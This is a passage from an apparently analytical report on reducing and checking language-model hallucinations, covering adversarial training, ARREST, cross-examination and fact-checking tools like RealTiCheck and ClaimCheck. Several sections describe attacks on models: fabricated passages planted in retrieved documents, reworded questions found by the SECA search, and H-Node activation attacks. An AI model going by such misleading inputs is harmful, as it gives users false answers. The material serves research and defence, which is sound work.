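Malik and colleagues conclude that training for robustness improves the model's grasp of what is in the picture. Their results support this only in comparison with other robust encoders, because plain CLIP still scored highest. An operator who expects manipulated images may accept the slightly lower score, but one who only wants fewer invented objects in ordinary pictures has no reason to switch from plain CLIP.

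Adversarial training also badly hurt performance when it started from plain CLIP. The average caption score on ordinary images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and question-answering accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Both still dropped to zero under the strongest attack. Malik and colleagues think that a model with fragile vision loses the link between images and words when it is repeatedly trained on worst cases.

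### Questions with false premises

For text, the adversary can supply questions that assume something false, such as "Why did Marie Curie decline the 1911 Nobel Prize?" She accepted it, so a model that answers without correcting the premise has to invent a reason. *ARREST* (Dasgupta, Basu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which GPT-4 described the work of Gabriela Alveraga Lopes, a physicist who does not exist.

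Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, propose adversarial training on trick questions of this kind. They illustrate it with an invented example and give no measurements. Lamba and colleagues write in their survey that adversarial training reduces hallucinations on adversarial or noisy inputs, but they give no figures either.

A full procedure would need sound questions as well as trick ones:

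1. Write each false-premise question together with a similar question whose premise is true, such as "Why did Marie Curie receive the 1911 Nobel Prize?"
2. Run the current model and keep the pairs on which it makes a mistake.
3. Train it to correct the premise in the trick question and to answer the sound one normally.
4. Write new pairs against the improved model and repeat.

Without the sound questions, the model could get a perfect training score by objecting to every question. The search in the second step makes the training adversarial. A fixed list of trick questions that the model already handles would teach it little.

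### Misleading documents and reworded questions

The adversary can also tamper with the evidence. ATM (Junda Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains a generator for retrieval-augmented generation against an attacker, a second model that fabricates misleading passages and mixes them with the genuine ones. The generator learns to give the correct answer anyway. The attacker then learns to write passages that make the correct answer less probable, and the two continue training in turns. This resembles the worst-case formula with added passages as the permitted changes, although the passages the attacker finds are not necessarily the most damaging ones possible.

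If two genuine passages give Curie's birth year as 1867 and a fabricated one gives 1876, the generator can learn to follow the majority or its own memory, which can conflict with faithfulness. FaithEval, one of the tests that Sharma and colleagues use, includes deliberately false passages, and an answer passes only if it follows them. A generator that has learned to override misleading passages could therefore fail. Before choosing which answers to reward, a developer has to decide when documents should take priority over the model's memory, for example when they are a company's own files.

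#### Rewordings that change the answer

Sharma and colleagues kept the documents fixed and searched for rewordings of the question that preserved its meaning but made the model's answer unfaithful to the documents. One of their search methods, SECA, uses language models to propose and screen rewordings, and needs only the text of the target model's answers. The table gives the share of answers that were faithful before the search and the share that stayed faithful under an equivalent rewording that SECA found.

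| Model | FaithEval, before | FaithEval, after | ANAH-v2, before | ANAH-v2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 72% | 22% | 100% | 76% |
| GPT-5-chat | 92% | 38% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 86% | 48% | 100% | 86% |

The passages in ANAH-v2 are shorter and easier than those in FaithEval, and they aren't designed to contradict common knowledge. The rewordings did much less harm there, so the steep falls on FaithEval are partly due to the difficulty of following a document that contradicts common knowledge. Sharma and colleagues tested mostly small models that do not reason before answering, and they leave open whether stronger reasoning models fail in the same way.

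Some of the failures were not hallucinations. About 23% of the successful attacks on commercial models made the model abstain or hedge, even though the documents contained the answer. The share was 33% to 56% for most of the methods used on open models. Several of these methods searched for wordings that would make the model say it could not answer. Unsupported or fabricated content appeared in only 6% to 20% of successful attacks, depending on the method. Other faults included misread documents and faulty inferences, and one answer could show several faults.

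The automatic judge is also imperfect at deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, so some of the rewordings may have changed the question slightly. Two annotators checked 150 examples and agreed with the judge fairly well on equivalence (kappas of 0.64 and 0.68) and better on hallucination (0.80 and 0.86).

These results show that a search can find damaging inputs in natural language, which is half of what adversarial training needs. Sharma and colleagues did not do the other half, training a model on the rewordings, but they list adversarial training among the defences to study next.

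### Changes to the model's activations

An adversary could alter the model's activations instead of its input text. In the worst-case formula, δ would then be a change to a hidden state. This would make the search easier, because activations are numbers that an algorithm can adjust gradually, like pixels. But a harmful change to a hidden state may not correspond to any text a user could type.

Yocam, Vaidyan and Wang (2026), in *H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models*, built an attack and a defence of this kind but did not train the model to withstand the attack. Their defence works during inference and leaves the weights unchanged:

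1. A probe learns to recognise hallucinated answers from the hidden state at the last token. The 50 entries of that state with the largest positive weights in the probe become the "H-Nodes".
2. For each H-Node, the software records a normal level b, the 80th percentile of its values for correct answers.
3. When the probe's hallucination score c is at least 0.45, the software lowers any H-Node whose value h is above b.

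The corrected value is

h − 0.9 × c × (h − b).

If h is 1.5, b is 1.0 and c is 0.8, the software subtracts 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, which leaves 1.14. A lower score would shrink the correction, so a doubtful verdict does less damage to a correct answer.

Yocam and colleagues gave the attacker a separate probe trained on different data. Only 14% to 36% of the attacker's H-Nodes were also on the defender's list, so one round of corrections neutralised 4% to 8% of the attack. The software then repeated the correction, each time choosing the entries still furthest above normal. This neutralised 69% of the attack in OPT-125M, a very small model, 37% in Phi-3-mini, 34% in Mistral 7B and 12.5% in Llama 3 8B.

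Those percentages measure how far the attacker's probe score returned to normal, not how many false answers the models gave. The four models scored 24% to 28% on multiple-choice questions before the defence, where guessing gives 25%, and the defence changed their scores by at most one percentage point. Yocam and colleagues state that this test only confirms that the defence does not damage the output, and does not measure a reduction in hallucinations. The threat is also narrow, because an attacker needs control of the software that runs the model, which an ordinary user of a chat service does not have.

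### ARREST: a corrector trained against a detector

In generative adversarial training, a generator and a detector learn from each other. The detector learns to tell the generator's output from genuine examples, and the generator learns to produce output that the detector accepts as genuine. Dasgupta and colleagues apply this to hidden states in ARREST. Its name and its edits to activations suggest a defence against perturbed activations, but ARREST does not train a model to withstand them. It trains an outside network to make helpful changes:

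1. Probes find the layer where hidden states for ordinary answers differ most clearly from the desired ones.
2. To obtain examples of desired states, the researchers give the model each question together with its correct answer and record the hidden states.
3. A small network, the corrector, edits the states that the model produces from the question alone.
4. A detector learns to distinguish edited states from desired ones, and the corrector learns to make them indistinguishable.
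5. During use, the corrector edits the model's hidden state at the chosen layer. The model's own weights never change.

The corrector's loss is log(1 − D) + λ × (squared distance to the desired state), where D is the detector's probability that the edited state is a desired one. The constant λ sets how closely the corrector must match the desired state. ARREST comes close to what "adversarial training at inference time" could sensibly mean, because it trains the corrector adversarially and then uses it during inference.

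The table shows the reported accuracy in per cent. DoLa and Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) are the steering methods that Guo and colleagues also tested.

| Model and test | Unmodified | DoLa | ITI | ARREST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, TruthfulQA | 13.8 | 45.4 | 44.3 | 47.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 12.6 | 42.3 | 46.2 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 21.0 | 25.3 | 23.5 | 26.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 10.1 | 14.3 | 14.7 | 49.2 |
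| Vicuna 7B, TruthfulQA | 24.1 | 24.6 | 31.9 | 40.4 |
| Vicuna 7B, TriviaQA | 15.0 | 24.1 | 15.7 | 35.6 |

ARREST scored highest in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test that Dasgupta and colleagues report. For Llama 3.1 on TruthfulQA, two methods that have the model review its own answer did slightly better.

The gains may be smaller than they look. Dasgupta and colleagues score answers with BLEURT, a program that estimates how similar an answer is to a reference. A model that knows the fact but rambles can get a low score, so a correction that makes it answer briefly would look like a gain in accuracy. DoLa's results hint at the same problem, though the tasks differ. It adds 30 points to Llama 2's trivia score in Dasgupta and colleagues' test, but hardly changed the accuracy of biographies in Guo and colleagues' test. Dasgupta and colleagues' comparison also doesn't separate the effect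 of the detector from the effect of copying the desired states, which needs no adversary. And as with RLFR's probes, the corrector can learn to fool the detector without making answers more accurate.

### Cross-examination during inference

A system can also set one model against another without training either of them. In *LM vs LM* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues had an examiner model question the model that made a claim. The examiner can ask several rounds of questions before it gives a verdict. If a model claims that Marie Curie died in Paris, the examiner might ask where she was treated in her last weeks and whether she returned to Paris afterwards. If the model names the sanatorium at Passy and says she never left it, the examiner can conclude that these answers conflict with the original claim.

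Cross-examination can catch invented claims because they often contradict the model's other answers, as when GPT-4 gave a false factorisation and rejected it in a separate session. Like semantic entropy, it can't expose a myth that the model repeats consistently. A true claim can also fail if the model gets a follow-up question wrong. The rewording experiments suggest that the examiner's wording may also cause false alarms by changing the model's answer, even when the relevant fact is in its context.

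Pesaranghader and Li describe a related method, in which a model criticises its own answer several times and the share of favourable verdicts becomes its confidence. In their example, two verdicts of "Yes" and one of "Unsure" about an interest-rate forecast give a confidence of about 66%. This is easier to set up than having one model cross-examine another, but it is less likely to draw out contradictory details, because each critic judges the same sentence.

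Neither method changes the generator. If a developer collected the claims that failed cross-examination and trained the generator on corrected versions, cross-examination would become the search stage of adversarial training.

### Can adversarial training reduce factual errors?

The case for using adversarial training against hallucination rests on five premises:

1. A search can find inputs that make the model hallucinate.
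2. The developer knows the correct response to each of them.
3. The model is able to learn that response.
4. The lesson carries over to inputs that the search did not find.
5. The benefit outweighs any harm to ordinary answers.

The first premise has good support from evidence on slightly altered pictures and reworded questions. The second holds when the answer is in the picture or in a supplied document. For open factual questions, somebody has to verify each question's premise and target answer. If the developer wrongly believes that a question's premise is false, training teaches the model to deny a fact.

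#### A missing fact stays missing

The third premise separates two kinds of error. A model that has learned that Curie accepted the 1911 prize can learn to use that knowledge when a question assumes the opposite. Dasgupta and colleagues intend ARREST for this situation, in which the model has learned the correct answer but does not normally produce it.

A trick question might also ask why a provincial painter left Lyon, where he never lived. If the model knows almost nothing about him, it has no basis for correcting the premise, so the best response it can learn is to say that it does not know. Searching for harder wordings will not teach it the painter's birthplace. Putting the birthplace into the target answer would have the same drawbacks as training on the gymnast's corrected birth date in the EVER example.

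#### False claims have no simple boundary

With images, a developer can define exactly which changes an attacker may make, and training against some of them also helps against others in that set and, to some extent, against changes outside it. Malik and colleagues trained with changes of up to 4/255, and the training also helped at 2/255 and 8/255 and against types of attack they had not used.

There is no similar limit on the false things a model might say. One birthday has 364 wrong dates, and a sentence with three facts can get any combination of them wrong. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Marie Curie was born in Kraków" have the same form, so nothing in the wording marks the second as false. Adversarial training may teach a model a general habit, such as checking a question's assumption before answering, or it may only teach the model to recognise the style of the training questions.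 Distinguishing the two requires a test with kinds of false premise that were absent from training, such as invented people after training on wrong dates, because a model could pass new questions from the same template either way.

#### Gains against needless refusals

Training a model on trick questions may make it more likely to reject sound ones. After such training, MiniGPT-4 invented fewer objects when answering questions about images, but the share of real objects it recognised fell from 79% to 71%. Other training methods that encourage caution have the same problem. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026), which combines hallucination reduction with a defence against adversarial inputs, cites R-Tuning, which trains models not to answer questions beyond their knowledge.

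Because most questions are sound, even a small rise in needless objections can cancel a large gain in correcting false premises. Suppose 100 of 2,000 questions have a false premise. Training raises the share of false premises the model corrects from 40% to 90%, and the share of sound questions it wrongly disputes from 1% to 6%. The model then corrects 50 more false premises but wrongly disputes 95 more sound questions.

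| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False premises accepted, out of 100 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound questions wrongly disputed, out of 1,900 | 19 | 114 |

In this hypothetical example, the training makes the model accept 50 fewer false premises but dispute 95 more sound questions. The training is worthwhile only if accepting a false premise does about twice as much harm as disputing a sound question.

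## Why some factual claims resist automatic verification

Adversarial training needs a correct answer to every training question, and a real-time check needs a correct verdict on every claim. To reach that verdict, a checker has to decide whether a sentence makes a checkable claim, split the sentence, restore any missing context, find evidence and judge what the evidence establishes. A mistake at any step can make the verdict wrong.

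### Deciding what to check

Many sentences fall between checkable claims, such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", and opinions, such as "Marie Curie was the most inspiring scientist of her age". For example, "Marie Curie struggled for recognition in France" is about the past, but no record can confirm or refute it. The French Academy of Sciences rejected her in 1911, yet the Sorbonne had already made her a professor.

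*Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021) lists four main kinds of claim: numerical claims, properties of entities and events, positions that someone took on a policy, and quotations. Each kind needs different evidence. For example, a web page that repeats a quotation doesn't establish that the person said it, because the page may have copied a misquotation from elsewhere.

Even claims that professional fact-checkers have examined can be unsuitable for automatic verification. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to filter X-Fact, a collection of 43,483 claims from fact-checking organisations, and kept 33,430 (77%) as verifiable.

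Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has worked on this step for years. *Towards Automated Factchecking* (2018) describes a set of 5,571 sentences, labelled as claims or non-claims, that the charity produced with academic partners. In *How AI can help fact checkers*, Full Fact explains that it asks language models who is claiming what in an article, or whether two claims mean the same thing. It asks these questions because the text contains the answers. It never asks a model whether a claim is true, which is the question an automatic checker has to answer.

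### Splitting a sentence can hide the error

"Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics" is false, because her 1911 prize was in Chemistry. A checker that only looks for invented entities will miss the error, because Curie, the year and the physics prize are all real. This is a relational error, one that connects real entities in a false way. A checker can also miss it by splitting the sentence into pieces too small to contain the false connection.

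| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911 | True |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics | True (in 1903) |
| Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics | False |

A checker that received only the first two claims would give the sentence a perfect score. Keeping the claim whole makes the error detectable, but the checker can still miss it. Pages about Curie often mention 1911, the Nobel Prize and physics close together, so a checker that doesn't match each prize to its year can wrongly count such a passage as support.

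Causal claims raise the same problem. "The bridge closed because a lorry hit it" splits into "The bridge closed" and "A lorry hit the bridge". Both can be true even if the bridge closed for planned repairs.

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI answers about the news. A model first extracts every claim that might be verifiable. A filter then keeps only those that stand alone, are specific enough to verify, contain a single assertion and preserve the meaning of the original text. The last two conditions can conflict. Splitting the sentence about the bridge into single assertions removes the word "because", and with it the causal claim, which is the part most likely to be wrong.

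### True claims that add up to a false picture

An answer can also mislead even when each claim in it is true of somebody. Suppose one John Carter is a footballer from Leeds and another is a judge from Hull. A model writes: "John Carter was born in Leeds. He played professional football. He later became a judge." A search for each claim finds a supporting page, but no one man fits all three claims.

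In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) found that a biography combining facts about different people with the same name can get a high FActScore, because the score treats each claim separately. Their alternative, D-FActScore, takes account of which person each claim describes. Checking single sentences in real time has the same weakness as FActScore. If "He later became a judge" is true of a different John Carter, a checker can catch the error only if it uses the earlier sentences to identify who "he" is.

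Omissions are even harder to check, because there is no false sentence to flag. UCL's *New tool spots and evaluates nutrition misinformation's potential for harm* describes Diet-MisRAT, a tool that rates nutrition content green, amber or red instead of true or false. It checks for hazardous omissions and manipulative framing as well as inaccuracy. For example, the claim that high-dose vitamin A is safer for a child than the MMR vaccine leaves out the risks of too much vitamin A. The researchers calibrated the tool against the judgements of nearly 60 specialists. A general checker would need similar knowledge of each subject to recognise what an answer should have included.

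### Restoring the context

The claim "He won it twice" can't be checked without context. A model first has to replace "he" and "it" with what they refer to, and its choice can determine whether the claim is judged true. Suppose the preceding sentence is "Linus Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954." The claim is true if "it" means the Nobel Prize, because Pauling also won the Peace Prize, but false if "it" means the Chemistry prize.

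The rewriting model can also correct an error by accident. If an answer gives the wrong field for Curie's 1911 prize, the model may write "Chemistry" when it restates the claim. The checker then approves the corrected claim, while the reader still sees the false one. Wilde and colleagues' condition that a claim preserve the original meaning guards against this, but applying that condition also depends on a model.

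The missing context is often a date. Wilde and colleagues give their raters the date of each answer so they can judge it by what was known at the time. PASS-FC, a checker described in *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025), adds the relevant time and entities to each claim before searching.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* shows the effect of leaving out such details. It is the first report from a benchmark that put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The chatbots answered many questions accurately, but they sometimes gave old information as current, and some presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

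TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the benchmark, gives examples of outdated answers. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

In another case, Gemini was asked how many migrants reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. It subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total of 14,526 up to 1 August and answered 12,210. The subtraction is correct, so a program that checked only the arithmetic would pass it. But the result includes the arrivals on 1 August, which is outside the first half of the year.

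### Finding the evidence

Checking some claims requires combining evidence from several pages. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives the invented example "The founder of Acme was born in France". Three passages together establish it: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The last passage mentions neither Acme nor Mira, so a search for the original claim may not find it. A checker with limited space can also lose one of the passages when a later search result takes its place.

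To measure how much the search matters, Pavlíček and colleagues checked 293 claims twice with the same nine-billion-parameter model. The claims came from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, which are based on Wikipedia, and from AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence from the web. In one test, the program searched small collections containing only evidence that human annotators had selected. In the other, it searched the full collections, about twenty million passages for Wikipedia. Accuracy was 17 to 29 percentage points lower with the full collections.

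More elaborate searches did not recover the loss. Pavlíček and colleagues let the model ask for missing facts, plan its questions in advance or choose its own search tools. Even with the small collections, these methods used two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain. A single search of those collections already found all the annotated evidence for 226 of 228 claims. The model was fairly small, so a stronger one might make better use of extra searches.

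Search results can also contain false evidence. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity fact-checks. That figure doesn't measure how much of the web is false, because fact-checkers select suspicious material. But if ten sites copy a fabricated story, a program that counts pages can treat the copies as ten confirmations.

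### Reading the evidence correctly

A checker can reach the wrong verdict even when its search finds the right passage. One claim in Pavlíček and colleagues' test was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the prosperity of the United States. The search found the sentence that contradicts it. The model correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the evidence refuted the claim, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The system accepted a "supported" verdict only if the model had marked at least one passage as supporting. The model had marked none, so the system changed the verdict to "not enough information".

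With the small collections, the standard version of the checker returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had labelled as supported or refuted. For 33 of them, the model had received all the annotated evidence. The model abstained on 15 of these 33, and rules like the one above overturned its definite verdict on the other 18.

Such rules are meant to stop a model from giving a verdict without grounds, and they also catch mistakes. On the AVeriTeC claims, though, they lowered accuracy by six points to 65.0%. An operator who saw only the final verdicts would probably conclude that the system needed a better search engine.

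### Refuted, unsupported, disputed and outdated claims

Claims that fail a check do so for different reasons, and a system that corrects text should treat them differently.

| Category | What the evidence shows | Example | Suitable correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | Reliable sources contradict the claim | Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics | Replace the false part |
| Unsupported | A search finds nothing for or against it | Marie Curie had a book of Polish poems beside her bed when she died | Omit it or mark it as unverified |
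| Disputed | Credible sources disagree | One poet wrote both the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey* | Describe the disagreement |
| Outdated | The claim was true but no longer is | Keir Starmer is Britain's prime minister (written in September 2026) | Update it or add a date |

A simple support check may wrongly pass a disputed claim because the first page it finds supports the claim, or an outdated one because an old page still confirms it.

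The usual benchmarks give developers little reason to handle these cases well. AVeriTeC has separate labels for conflicting evidence and for insufficient evidence, but together they cover only 14.6% of the claims in its development set, so a system that never used either could still score 85.4%. Putta and colleagues note that Papelo, an entry in a 2024 competition based on AVeriTeC, was instructed not to use them. Pavlíček and colleagues report that no system in the second competition scored above 0.1 on either category. *CoVer* (2026) describes a method designed for claims with conflicting evidence.

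#### Why missing evidence is a poor reason to call a claim false

Whether a failed search counts against a claim depends on how likely the search was to find evidence if the claim were true. Let h be the share of claims that are false and s the chance that a search finds support for a true claim. If false claims never find support, the share of claims without support that are actually false is

h / [h + (1 − h)(1 − s)].

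Suppose 20% of claims are false. For a famous person, a search might find support for 90% of the true claims. By the formula, 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.08), or 71%, of the unsupported claims would then be false. For an obscure person, a search might find support for only 30% of the true claims, and the share would fall to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.56), or 26%. A system that deleted every unsupported claim would then delete almost three true claims for each false one. Models make more errors about obscure people, but even if half of the claims were false, the share would rise only to 59%.

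The absence of a fact-check is even less informative. Professional fact-checkers mostly write about falsehoods. *Fact-check?* (2026) found that only 8.0% of 118,112 claims examined by 39 organisations received a verdict of true or mostly true. Their archives will therefore rarely include a true claim about an ordinary subject.

Evaluations deal with missing evidence in opposite ways. VeriScore counts undecided claims as unsupported. In NewsBench, Wilde and colleagues tell their experts to answer "false" only if evidence clearly contradicts the claim, and otherwise "true", even if the matter is ambiguous. Song and colleagues labelled 320 claims, many of them undecided. The error rate for these claims would be about 45% under VeriScore's rule and about 3% under NewsBench's.

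#### How far people agree

Professional fact-checkers rarely contradict each other outright. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023) compared 749 claims that the American organisations Snopes and PolitiFact had both examined. After the researchers adjusted for minor differences in ratings, only one pair of verdicts conflicted. But fact-checkers prefer claims for which evidence is available, so these claims were probably easier to settle than a random sentence in a model's answer. *FACTors* (2025), which describes the collection of 118,112 claims, warns that different organisations can give the same claim different verdicts.

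Agreement is lower for ordinary claims in AI answers. Wilde and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their experts reached 0.83 when they classified the type of source an answer cited, but only 0.39 when they judged claims. Experts can agree on most claims and still have an alpha of 0.39. If each expert marked 20% of claims as false, for example, that alpha would mean they gave the same label to about 80% of claims. Most of that agreement would be on claims they marked as true, but a hallucination checker depends on agreement about the false ones.

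This uncertainty also affects automatic checkers. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) reports that its system's errors often coincided with noisy data or ambiguous fact-checks, so some may not be errors. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), two automatic checkers examined 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. One found 28.8% of the claims unsupported and the other 11.0%, but only 8.7% were unsupported according to both.

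### RealTiCheck: checking claims from the last 24 hours

Recent news is especially difficult, because the evidence is sparse and may still change. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, present RealTiCheck, a tool that helps professional fact-checkers decide which new claims need their attention. Homeland Security Newswire's *New AI-powered Tool Aims to Support Professional Fact-Checkers* outlines how it works:

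1. The user chooses which news organisations to trust.
2. A language model writes five questions that challenge the claim.
3. The program searches the chosen sources and takes the top ten results for each question, so it may read up to 50 results per claim.
4. It divides the results into passages and analyses each one for evidence about the claim.
5. It combines the results into a verdict of "supported" or "not supported".

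Kumar emphasises that the tool doesn't call claims true or false, only whether the sources support them.

On benchmark datasets, RealTiCheck reached a macro-F1 of 0.81. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each verdict, so a checker can't do well by always choosing the more common one. Using only mainstream news as evidence improved macro-F1 by 5.9%, using only relevant documents improved it by 14.7%, and doing both improved it by 19.1%.

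Arya and colleagues also found that letting the majority of the evidence decide often gave poor results. A threshold that the user can adjust worked better. At a high threshold, the tool accepts a claim only if most of the evidence supports it, while at a low one, support from a minority of the evidence is enough.

#### The trial with fact-checkers

For the main trial, Arya and colleagues hired seven professional fact-checkers, who examined 174 claims over six days. Each claim was less than 24 hours old. The researchers then compared the fact-checkers' verdicts with RealTiCheck's.

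| Setting | Measure for "supported" verdicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 75% evidence threshold | Precision | 0.88 |
| 25% evidence threshold | F1 | 0.83 |
| Only claims on which the fact-checkers agreed unanimously | F1 | 0.87 |

Precision here is the share of claims the tool marked "supported" that the fact-checkers also considered supported. At the strict threshold, about one in eight "supported" verdicts was wrong by the fact-checkers' standard. F1 was higher on claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous, which suggests that some of the tool's apparent mistakes were on claims they disagreed about among themselves.

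Homeland Security Newswire reports that the tool agreed with the fact-checkers 87% of the time. That number probably comes from the F1 of 0.87, which is not a rate of agreement. Suppose the fact-checkers consider 70 of 100 claims supported. If the tool marks 70 as supported and is right about 61 of them, its F1 is 0.87, but it agrees with the fact-checkers on only 82 claims.

F1 for "supported" verdicts also depends heavily on how many claims are supported. If 70 of 100 claims were supported, a tool that accepted all 100 would have a precision of 0.70, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.82. The trial used English text from mainstream news, where many claims are likely to be accurate. Its results are promising for sorting a fact-checker's workload, but they are weaker evidence of how many false claims the tool would catch in a language model's answer.

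### ClaimCheck: a small model with web search

ClaimCheck, by Putta and colleagues, has a similar purpose but uses Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. The model plans web searches, summarises each useful article and combines the summaries into one analysis. If information is missing, it searches again. It then assigns the claim one of AVeriTeC's four verdicts and writes an explanation.

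Putta and colleagues tested ClaimCheck on the 500 claims in AVeriTeC's development set. They excluded pages published after each claim so that ClaimCheck couldn't retrieve the professional fact-check.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without evidence | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o without evidence | 53.2% |
| Answering "refuted" every time | 61.0% |
| PASS-FC, with GPT-4o | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o with OpenAI's web search | 74.6% |
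| HerO, with Llama 3.1 70B | 75.2% |
| ClaimCheck, with Qwen3-4B | 76.4% |

The third row follows from the labels, because 61% of the claims are refuted. Without evidence, both models did worse than this. ClaimCheck beat HerO by six claims out of 500, too few to establish that it is better. But its result shows that a small model can match much larger ones if it has good evidence and separate steps for using it. Reasoning mattered more than size in a test on 100 claims. Accuracy fell from 75% to 54% when the model stopped writing out its reasoning, while a Qwen model eight times larger did no better than the small one.

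Results on a development set can be optimistic, because developers often adjust their systems to it. *Fathom*, a checker designed for speed, scored 0.34 on the development set of the 2025 AVeriTeC competition and 0.20 on the test set. (The competition's scoring differs from the accuracy in the table.)

Comparing ClaimCheck's 76.4% with RealTiCheck's 0.81 doesn't show which is better, because the two use different datasets and measures, and ClaimCheck has four possible verdicts while RealTiCheck has two.

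### Full Fact's test of chatbots

Many people ask a chatbot whether something is true. In February 2026, Full Fact began testing this with claims it was about to fact-check. Its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about each claim just before publishing an article on it, and asked again after publication.

In five months, Full Fact identified 39 major errors, 33 of them before its articles appeared and six afterwards. Several models labelled an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair plane window as real. A Gemini model correctly found no reports that Prince William had challenged London's mayor over the city's priorities, but then added the false claim that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs, citing the kind of fake news articles that Full Fact often debunks. A checker that only compared the claim with the linked pages would probably have passed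 it.

Publishing the fact-checks often led to better answers. Grok and one Gemini model used them to correct their answers about a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission, while two other Gemini models repeated the error. Grok also withdrew an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, but then gave the false answer that he was not mayor of New York.

Full Fact gives no total number of questions, so the figure of 39 isn't an error rate. Some of the 39 entries also cover several models that made the same mistake. A fact-checking organisation had picked out the claims as suspicious, and 27 of the 33 errors before publication involved pictures or videos. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often chatbots get ordinary written facts wrong.

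OpenAI also said that the developer interfaces Full Fact used were not the typical ChatGPT experience, and noted that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and said that, in its own retest, the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when published fact-checks could have supplied the answers.

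Two other tests do give rates. DW reports that journalists from 22 public broadcasters found major factual errors in 20% of AI assistants' answers about the news, and serious sourcing problems in 31%. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, tested the chatbots on ten false claims it had chosen, so this rate doesn't describe ordinary use either.

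### What a check can settle in seconds

ClaimCheck takes an average of 66 seconds per claim on a data-centre processor. An answer with 23 claims, the average that VeriScore finds, would take about 25 minutes to check one claim at a time. Checking the claims in parallel would take little more than a minute, but most models would finish writing long before then.

GPT-4o with web search took only about one second per claim in Putta and colleagues' test and was nearly as accurate. But the researchers couldn't stop it from reading pages published after the claim, and it often found the professional fact-check. Finding an existing fact-check is a good way to check an answer about a well-known myth quickly, but there may be none for a claim from this morning's news, as in the first round of Full Fact's test.

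A check that must finish within seconds is therefore most useful for specific, stable facts stated outright on one reliable page, such as a famous person's birthplace. For current office-holders, prices and rules, the system also needs a source with a recent date. A claim like the one about Acme's founder may need several searches, each depending on the previous result, so extra processors won't shorten the wait much.

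When a check runs out of time, the safest verdict is "not checked", which should be separate from "unsupported" and "false". A system that rolls back every claim it can't confirm in two seconds will delete many true statements about obscure subjects, and the generator may replace them with safer but less useful ones. The system could instead show the sentence marked as unchecked and finish the check in the background, or hold the sentence back if a mistake could do serious harm.

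A system that checks single sentences, however quickly, also needs to check the finished answer for blended biographies and harmful omissions. Until the answer is complete, the model could still mention a missing risk in the next paragraph.

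## How far an imperfect checker can be trusted

A verdict that arrives in time can still be wrong, so an operator has to decide how much weight to give each flag. The right weight depends on the checker's error rates and on how often the generator is wrong.

### What a flag is worth

On long answers, the probes of Obeso and colleagues had roughly 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate. If a checker with these rates reads an answer with 60 claims, 30% of them false, it flags on average 12.6 of the 18 false claims and 4.2 of the 42 correct ones, so 75% of its flags are right. The table repeats the calculation for more accurate generators.

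| Share of claims that are false | Hallucinations flagged | Correct claims flagged | Flags that are right | Unflagged claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12.6 | 4.2 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 4.2 | 5.4 | 44% | 3.6% |
| 2% | 0.8 | 5.9 | 12.5% | 0.7% |

With recall r, false positive rate f and a share h of false claims, the precision is

rh / [rh + f(1 − h)].

A better generator makes fewer false claims and more correct ones that a checker can flag by mistake, so flags become less reliable unless the checker improves too. When 2% of claims are false, the checker raises seven false alarms for every hallucination it catches. Its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.5% to bring precision back to 75%. If 0.8% of claims were false, the rate reported for GPT-5.2 Thinking, one flag in 19 would be right.

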